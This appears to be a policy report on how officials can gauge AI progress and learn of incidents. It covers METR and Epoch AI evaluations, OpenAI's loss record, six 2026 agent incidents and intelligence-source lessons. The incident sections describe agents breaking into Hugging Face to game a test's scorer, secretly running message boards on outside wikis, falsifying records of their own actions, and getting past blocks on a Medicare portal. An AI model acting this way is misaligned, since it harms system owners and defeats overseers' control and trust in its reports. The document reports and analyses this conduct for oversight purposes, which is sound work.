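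The answer options were a more basic flaw. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, surveying more people and using neutral wording.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research. METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

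Anthropic's later evidence is broader. For Mythos, the company polled 130 people on the workplace chat service Slack, according to METR's survey paper. That is a far better sample size, although people who answer a poll may differ from those who ignore it. When METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 before the model's November release, it used a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at the company, and also tested how well the model could speed up the training of a small language model. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

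### A test of invention

On October 7, 2026, Epoch AI reported a more direct test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. After running experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

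Epoch AI's result doesn't contradict an employee who thinks AI could soon replace a junior colleague. The test measured invention on one difficult problem, and most entry-level researchers have never invented an important training method. The survey asked for a forecast about their whole job, which includes running experiments, fixing code and analysing results. A model could do most of that while failing Epoch AI's test.

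Neither shows officials how much AI speeds up research that people still direct, a criticism METR made of Anthropic's survey. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously.

METR tried to estimate that effect in an 11-week assessment of Anthropic, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The assessment drew on internal test results, computing and staffing data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

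Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on redacted material.

Simple counts of output would be easier to publish but can mislead. Kwa, a METR researcher, has argued that a large rise in the amount of code Anthropic produces does not necessarily speed up its research by the same proportion. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it instantaneous, the other half would take as long as before, so research could at most double in speed. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sensibly presents several kinds of evidence side by side, including researchers'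 views, the number of experiments and how heavily staff use AI agents.

### The slowdown that staff described in 2024

In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the work, that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less than the company had hoped. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and many readers concluded that AI progress was stalling. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

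Epoch AI looked at four measures of AI ability and found that progress accelerated on three of them at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth showed no acceleration, possibly because models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

The staff accounts were about pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. The new gains came largely from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the approaches that work. OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model two months before the reports, so the evidence for a different conclusion was already public.

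The staff seem to have had a point about pretraining itself. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's later figures as showing little improvement in text prediction between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Oddly, GPT-4.5 was the exception, predicting text about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. It therefore disappointed more because better prediction brought limited benefits than because it failed to predict better.

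An official in 2024 could have learned from these sources that one route to better models was in trouble, well before any public data showed it. To predict the pace of AI as a whole, the official would have needed to ask people who worked on the other stage.

The same distinction may matter for Anthropic's recent acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger points out that the 2024 speed-up on Epoch AI's capability index came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models show a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. The blogger suggests that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, which would leave less of the acceleration for METR to attribute to AI help.

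### OpenAI's loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its models predicted text after pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. The measure is called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Researchers give the model text it has never seen and record the probability *p* it assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69.

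*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots OpenAI's figures for METR by release date and fits two straight lines that meet where the trend changes, in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The second rate is 7.1 times the first, which is the source of METR's statement that loss has been falling about seven times faster.

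If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, a model that gave correct tokens a 50% probability would give them about 51% after a year at the old rate and 58% after a year at the new one. Half a year at the new rate brings about as much progress as three and a half years at the old rate. METR's calculation left out an unreleased internal model that, by Mowshowitz's reading, does even better.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each further improvement normally requires a larger increase in computing power. But the second line covers only about nine months. A company that began releasing its models sooner after training would also appear to progress faster on a chart of release dates, even if its research had not sped up.

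In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues for a plainer explanation: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the jump is mostly OpenAI catching up, and the rate should drop once the backlog runs out. The next few models will help settle this.

### Choosing what to publish

OpenAI chose the test text, the models and the publication date. The text came from its own code, which outsiders can't inspect. A model trained on more code would also improve faster on this text than on ordinary prose. OpenAI admits the sample was small. Mowshowitz also worries that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores. Measuring loss per character would largely remove that problem.

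OpenAI probably didn't invent the measure to make itself look good. According to *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion of that model among OpenAI staff, the staff already considered the company's private code their best test because they knew the model had not trained on it. They joked that a model "is its monorepo loss", meaning its score on that code.

OpenAI had more freedom in choosing when to release the record. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released it to support a proposal that companies set common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would also give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the release "great and rare transparency". That description is fair, but officials received the record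 nine months after the trend changed, and no rule requires OpenAI to publish the next figure if it is less convenient.

A limit based on loss would also miss much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve and also objected to relying on loss alone. A regulator that wanted comparable figures could keep a secret collection of text, have every company's models predict it, and also record their scores on capability tests.

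### What staff were in a position to know

Insiders had signalled the recovery in pretraining long before the loss record came out. gw recounts that in about March 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition. Brockman had an interest in promoting the model, but the figures OpenAI published that November fit his description.

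Brockman and the people who described Orion could compare a finished model with earlier ones and with the company's expectations. The programmers in METR's trial had to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, a time none of them had observed. The 16 Anthropic employees surveyed had an even harder task, because they had to judge what a model might do with tools nobody had built yet.

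An official interviewing a researcher would do better to ask whether the last training run met its forecast than to ask how much faster AI makes the team. The researcher may well know whether the run met its forecast, and the company should have a record of both the forecast and the result.

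## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 came to light

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. During 2026, agents that companies were training or testing repeatedly got into websites and computer systems they had no permission to use. The table shows how six of these cases came to light.

| Event | Who noticed first | How a government learned | Time taken | What came out later |
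|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July 9–13 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face told law enforcement; OpenAI told the EU | Hugging Face went public 3 days after the attack ended, OpenAI after 8 | OpenAI had seen warning signs since May |
| German-language wiki, from May | The site's moderator, by June | OpenAI told the EU on an undisclosed date | About four months until the press reported it | Agents had used more than ten other sites |
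| Australian Medicare statistics portal, June 18 | Apparently OpenAI | OpenAI told the government | 84 days | The government says the agent also wrote files to a server |
| Claude's entry into three organisations' systems | Anthropic | Anthropic disclosed it | Known by the end of July | Anthropic had reported four such cases by the end of September |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police, July | Anthropic, in late September | Anthropic told the police | More than two months | – |
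| 20 incomplete applications on a US visa website | Anthropic | Anthropic disclosed it | Disclosed in October | – |

### What Hugging Face could see

The first public account of the largest case was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. The company had detected an intruder that week and concluded that it was an autonomous system of AI agents. Staff used a log of more than 17,000 events to work out which systems the agents had entered and which passwords and keys they had taken. They reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it.

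Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own computers, and in hours did work that would usually take days. Hugging Face's account was unusually independent because it needed no evidence or software from the company that turned out to be responsible.

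Hugging Face published a longer reconstruction on July 27, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes as a minute-by-minute account of roughly 17,600 actions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to it, so it was less independent than the first one. It also covered only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. According to a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, staff reconstructed them from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

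### What OpenAI said first, and what it added later

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged odd activity in its research systems. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. The companies had been investigating the same agents separately, and they needed both sets of records to connect OpenAI's agents to the attack.

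On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that OpenAI had described a separate escape a day earlier, by a pre-release model that posted to GitHub. AI executives pressed for more details. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman dodged journalists' questions on July 23, saying the company was still investigating.

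OpenAI's first statement also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true only in a narrow sense, because OpenAI had not detected the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening. In an August technical report, OpenAI explained that the July 19 alert concerned agents attacking its own systems and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

On July 28, OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. But according to the technical report, a different internal model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, had regained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. These statements can both be true, and OpenAI may not have worked out what happened on July 19 by the time it made the first one. Still, someone who read only the July 28 statement could easily have concluded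 that the month's problems had nothing to do with the company's next product.

The most important additions were the warnings OpenAI had missed. On May 26, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. On June 27, an alert led responders to a similar board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a server. They rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these warnings could have prompted an earlier response.

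Hugging Face could not have seen any of this. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses within 72 hours, officials would have known about the July 5 discovery by July 8, three days before the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. Officials might not have acted in time, but they could have asked why testing had resumed.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine how its agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They also analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. They published their findings on August 26 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*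 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the hacking test, all supposedly isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in, although they recognised that it was outside their assignment.

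The investigators also revised OpenAI's explanation of the motive. Because of flaws in the test, many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system, and less to steal solutions. This matters to government testers because agents that try to fool one automated scorer may try to fool others. Hugging Face could not have learned the motive from a log of the agents' actions, which doesn't record their reasons.

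The unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and the released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for about 5%. That split matters for whether the EU's AI Act covers the breach, but the released model also took part. OpenAI's technical report describes one GPT-5.6 agent that ran code on a Hugging Face production server.

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search favours agents that attacked and could miss those that refused or stopped pursuing it. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied another, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had come into contact with the message board. To check how complete the collection was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that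 wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A regulator could use the same check on any records a company hands over.

### Records that the agents had falsified

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. All the falsifications they noticed were small, obvious experiments, apparently meant to trick the test's automated scorer rather than people. The true share was probably higher, because the software they used to search for tampering missed some cases. They also could not rule out more skilful tampering that left no trace, but they thought it unlikely because they would have expected to find some attempts of intermediate skill as well.

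Another weakness of the message record is that OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages in any way that mattered. But they could not check what the agents did on July 19, because OpenAI had limited the investigation to events through July 13. A company could avoid this problem by continuously copying its logs to a system that its agents can't reach.

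The evidence was also hard to check because there was so much of it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of 2 million tokens is about 1.5 million words, which would take a person around 100 hours to read. Reading 1,300 of that length would take one person working full time about 65 years. The investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

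The model made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. It once missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and it played down an act that the investigators considered plainly deceptive. They saw no specific evidence that it had lied but were not confident they would have noticed. As at Hugging Face, safeguards initially blocked the analysis, and OpenAI had to switch some of them off. Repeating part of the work with another developer's open-weight model, on OpenAI's own computers, would provide a second opinion without sending the transcripts outside the company.

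### What OpenAI kept out of scope

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. It used about $400,000 worth, mostly because it needed so much AI analysis.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company had included more than 100. It also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. The investigators stated at the top of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

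The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. GovAI has criticised this kind of gap in voluntary investigations. The June 26 start date was enough to exclude the message boards that agents had been using in training since May. OpenAI said it chose that date because a model first gained administrator access to the server then. The agreement did not cover checking this claim.

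Wijk and colleagues replied that OpenAI had been "very forthcoming". It had let them in while its own investigation was still under way, invited them back twice and given them more data when they asked. They thought this set an excellent precedent. They also admitted that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

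The investigators have a strong case that the access was worth having, because no other outsider has explained in such detail why the agents acted as they did. But the critics are right that a company shouldn't decide which of its own failures an investigator may examine. The arrangement also depends on goodwill, and in October OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR.

Conversations with staff partly made up for the investigation's limited scope. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up various unauthorised message boards since at least May. The investigators mentioned this in a footnote, nine days before the public learned about one of those boards.

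### The German wiki

On September 4, Seetharaman and Satter (2026) revealed in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, had found more than 15,000 edits there in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts their count at roughly 17,000 posts and reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June.

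The researchers suspected OpenAI because about half of the agents used names that suggested a link to the company, and much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. This was weak evidence, since anyone can choose a username and many companies rent computers from Microsoft. The researchers also saw that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site after the episode, which is harder to explain as a coincidence. OpenAI confirmed its involvement after the story appeared.

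Insiders provided information that was missing from the site's records. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people said that attempts to widen the company's investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. But Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, pointed out that the company did not say in its later statement when it had learned of the takeover. The staff visits to the site support the insiders' claim that OpenAI already knew, but not their account of why it stayed silent.

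Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. In its July 28 update, OpenAI had said publicly that it had not identified any other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face breach. A statement like that can remain true however many smaller incidents a company finds, so officials should ask for a list of every incident.

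OpenAI used very similar wording in September, after *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman, 2026) described the findings of six separate investigators or groups. The investigators had traced the agents by searching other websites for identical text, similar usernames and the same obscure research questions. One researcher counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, while Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify every site. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said that OpenAI had not contacted him.

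Accounts conflict on what OpenAI told the EU. Euractiv reported that the company had made no formal report about the wiki. Nolan wrote on September 7 that the European Commission had confirmed receiving one but would not say when. Both could be right if OpenAI filed the report late. The Commission could settle the question by publishing the date.

Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters that the wiki case suggests rogue behaviour may not be limited to cybersecurity tests. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were taking a hacking test with some safeguards switched off, so the test might have caused their behaviour. But the researchers who found the wiki activity think the agents in that case were answering difficult research questions and had permission only to read the web.

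### Eighty-four days in Australia

On September 24, the Australian government revealed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on its Medicare statistics portal in June, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The AI Incident Database dates the event to June 18 and reports that the agent got past repeated blocks while researching public spending on medicine. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Counting from June 18, officials would have heard on about September 10, two weeks before they told the public.

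Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman and questioned the delay, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). Albanese also said the agent had written files to an internal server, which OpenAI's published account does not confirm. Both sides say there is no evidence that the agent reached personal medical records. The government controls the portal and can have forensic specialists examine it, an advantage it rarely has in disputes with AI companies.

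The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to notice the problem and the time it then took to tell Australia. The main fault was poor monitoring if OpenAI discovered the access only while reviewing its agents' behaviour after the Hugging Face breach, but slow disclosure if its staff knew in June. A deadline that starts on discovery would hardly have sped up Anthropic's report to the Philadelphia police, but it could have exposed the wiki case weeks earlier. Officials should therefore ask for the dates of both the event and its discovery.

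### Who found what

The owners of affected systems were often the first to notice. On October 5, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that the foundation discovered this itself rather than hearing it from OpenAI. Owners have direct evidence and little reason to protect the AI company. But they see only their own systems, and the owner of a neglected hobby site may not notice a problem for months.

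Each victim saw only their own case, and independent researchers connected them. The researchers could do this only where agents had left public traces, so they could not have found the message boards inside OpenAI. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

Governments depended on the companies for information about incidents that left few public traces. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems during a security exercise. The Nightly's *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing* quotes the company's explanation that, because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, the test had internet access and Claude treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic also described the incident as less severe than OpenAI's. That seems fair, since Claude had used only basic techniques and had not needed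 to escape from its test environment, but the comparison also suited Anthropic.

OpenAI became more open after the wiki story. On September 16, it published a framework for reporting misalignment, which is when a model behaves in ways people didn't intend. It also disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission or hidden their mistakes. Outsiders would probably never have discovered most of these incidents. But OpenAI chose which ones to describe, and nobody outside the company can tell how many it left out.

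Employees had information that victims and researchers could not see. For example, they knew that colleagues had raised concerns about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach and that OpenAI already knew about the wiki. The public learned both facts from journalists after the harm had occurred. Employees might have reported them sooner to a confidential government contact.

Officials knew first-hand about the unauthorised actions during UK AISI's hacking tests because the institute ran them. In other cases, they relied on public news reports. On August 11, Australia's cyber agency, ASD (2026), warned the public about an AI assistant that had changed gym bookings without approval and removed another customer from a waiting list. The agency cited an ABC News report from the day before.

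News reports and public databases can also be wrong. Wheatley wrote that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face breach until Hugging Face told it several weeks later, but OpenAI announced its role just eight days after the attack ended. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international database, dates the start of the wiki takeover to May 2023, three years too early. An official who used that entry to chart the growth of agent incidents would put one of the most important cases of 2026 in the wrong year.

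## What intelligence agencies have learned about human sources

Intelligence agencies have spent decades deciding how far to trust people who say they know a secret. Official inquiries have examined some of the agencies' worst mistakes in detail. In other well-documented cases, one person revealed something that cameras and intercepted messages had missed.

### An engineer code-named Curveball

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, but Iraq had probably destroyed them in 1991 and 1992. The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) attributes the error mainly to the agencies' reliance on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He had told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories. After the war, investigators found no evidence that the laboratories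 had ever existed.

The US Defense Department circulated almost 100 of Curveball's reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without being able to question him. The foreign intelligence service handling him said he refused to see Americans and spoke no English, but when an American official met him in May 2000, Curveball spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. By early 2001 the service described him as "out of control" and could not find him.

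Nobody took full responsibility for checking the source. The Defense Department unit that passed on his reports saw itself as a "conduit" and left the checking to analysts. But analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, and a well-informed liar could pass that test.

In the autumn of 2002, a CIA division chief asked the foreign intelligence service's representative for access to Curveball. The representative said that seeing Curveball would be "a waste of time" and that Curveball might be a fabricator, but added that the service would deny this in public. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", assuming that the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

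At a heated meeting that December, one of the division chief's staff argued against relying on Curveball, saying his reports had improved over time and then declined once he had the right to stay in his new country. An analyst who found the reports detailed and accurate won the argument. According to the WMD Commission, the criticism became milder as people wrote it down and passed it up the CIA. Nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the doubts before he described the laboratories to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

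Five senior officials from the German service that handled Curveball told the journalists Drogin and Goetz that they had warned the Americans that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. These officials had a reputation to protect, however, and the commission found that their service had continued to back his reports officially. The transcripts of his interviews could have shown what he said, but the CIA didn't ask for them until less than two weeks before Powell's speech, three years after the first reports arrived.

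The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (2005) reported that he was not in Iraq for some of the time he claimed to have worked on the weapons. It also reported that CIA analysts who urged the agency to admit its mistake had lost their jobs.

### Confirmation that confirmed very little

Besides Curveball, the agencies cited three sources for the claim about mobile laboratories, each of whom had supplied one report. Intelligence officers had already judged one of them to be a fabricator, and the Defense Department had issued a warning about him in May 2002. But the department did not withdraw his report, so analysts started using it again that July. Another source took back his story in 2003.

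Analysts had also confirmed the locations of some buildings Curveball had described. His critic at the December meeting replied that this showed only that Curveball had been there. Someone who had visited a site could describe it correctly whether or not anyone made weapons there, so the description had a likelihood ratio of about 1 for weapons production, meaning it was almost no evidence either way.

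The president's daily briefing added to the false impression. Its short articles had attention-grabbing headlines, and a series of them on the same subject looked like growing evidence even when every article relied on the same source. News stories about an AI company can mislead officials in the same way if they all go back to the same two employees, for the reasons given in the earlier arithmetic on repeated warnings.

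### When a lack of evidence counts as proof

Satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts discounted this and speculated that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. UN inspectors had searched for the laboratories for years without success. In a memorandum, the CIA took this as a sign that the laboratories were "well hidden".

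Analysts reasoned the same way about physical evidence. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies thought it wanted them to enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions as tubes Iraq used in ordinary rockets and had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story.

The agencies' suspicion had a reasonable origin. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they had thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They learned afterwards that it had been much closer, and they were determined not to miss another hidden programme.

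Officials who test AI models could make the same mistake. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, so some suspicion of a reassuring result is justified. But an official who treats a high score as proof of danger and a low score as proof of concealment can't learn anything from the test. One safeguard is for officials to write down beforehand which results would reduce their concern and what traces they would expect to find if the model were hiding something.

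The agencies also neglected easy checks. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The CIA did not examine them properly for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. The documents had forged signatures and incorrect job titles, and one referred to Wednesday, July 7, 2000, which was a Friday. An official who receives a leaked test record from an AI company should start with checks as simple as these.

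### The defector who was right

Iraq's weapons programmes also provide one of the best examples of a human source helping to uncover the truth. Before the Gulf War, US agencies thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. Iraq had actually produced 30,165 litres and loaded some of it into bombs and missile warheads.

Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995, when import records and a defection put it under pressure. UN inspectors confronted it with records showing that in 1988 it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its civilian laboratories could need. The records could not show what Iraq had done with the material. Then in August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons industry, defected. After he left, Iraq could no longer be sure which lies inspectors would believe, which may be why it released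 a large collection of documents.

Kamil also told the inspectors that Iraq had since destroyed its weapons. This was largely true, but it influenced American officials much less than what he revealed about the programme's past. People who accept a source's alarming statements should explain why they reject the same source's reassuring ones.

### What spies and satellites could each see

The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme from satellites fairly easily, because a factory for growing dangerous bacteria can look much like a vaccine plant. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a huge programme inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in much more detail. The two men had worked at different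 levels of Biopreparat, so Alibek could confirm Pasechnik's account from his own experience, but specialists have disputed some of Alibek's more dramatic claims about particular weapons.

Satellites were much better than human sources at counting missiles. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, a supposed lead known as the "missile gap". A US intelligence estimate of June 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. By September the estimate had fallen to 10 to 25, and even that was too high.

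New satellite photographs accounted for most of the change. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who had begun spying for Britain and the United States that April, had also said that Soviet leaders were exaggerating their strength. The June estimate understandably remained high even though he had begun talking, since one officer could not have counted launchers across the whole country. Penkovsky was more useful for interpreting photographs. The missile manuals he supplied helped analysts identify the weapons photographed in Cuba in October 1962. An AI company's employee could similarly help officials by explaining what the entries in a test log mean.

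### Israel's surprises in 1973 and 2023

Ashraf Marwan, an aide to the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat and the son-in-law of Sadat's predecessor, was one of the most valuable spies in Israel's history. He gave Israel genuine Egyptian documents, which helped convince its military intelligence service that Egypt would not start a war until it had long-range bombers and missiles that could threaten Israel's airfields. Sadat dropped that condition in late 1972, but senior Israeli officers still believed it held, and they dismissed Egypt's preparations in the autumn of 1973 as an exercise.

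On the night before the war, Marwan warned the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that Egypt and Syria would attack around sunset the next day. The attack began at about 2 p.m. Eli Zeira, then the head of military intelligence, later argued that Marwan was a double agent who had warned Israel too late and given the wrong hour on purpose. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph argues that Marwan was loyal to Israel, since a double agent would have had little reason to give any warning, and that the Egyptians had changed the hour. Bar-Joseph's case seems stronger. Zeira also had a personal interest in blaming Marwan, because an official inquiry had held Zeira responsible for the failure. But Marwan's loyalty would not have prevented Israel's main mistake, which was to keep relying on outdated information.

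Before Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023, Israel had cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns along its border with Gaza, and it intercepted much of what Hamas said. According to the *New York Times*, it had also obtained Hamas's plan for a large attack more than a year earlier. In July 2023, a veteran analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Young soldiers who watched the border cameras had also reported unusual activity, but their superiors believed that Hamas did not want a major war.

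Israel's technical systems had collected useful information, but senior officers dismissed warnings from the people studying it. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach were in a similar position. An agency can reduce the risk of dismissing such warnings by letting staff send dissenting assessments past their immediate superiors and requiring a written answer.

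### A letter for the source and a number for the report

Many armed forces and intelligence agencies grade reports from human sources with a letter and a number, a system that dates from the 1940s. The letter shows how reliable the source has been, and the number shows how likely the report is to be true. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) gives the US Army's version.

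| Source | Meaning | Report | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

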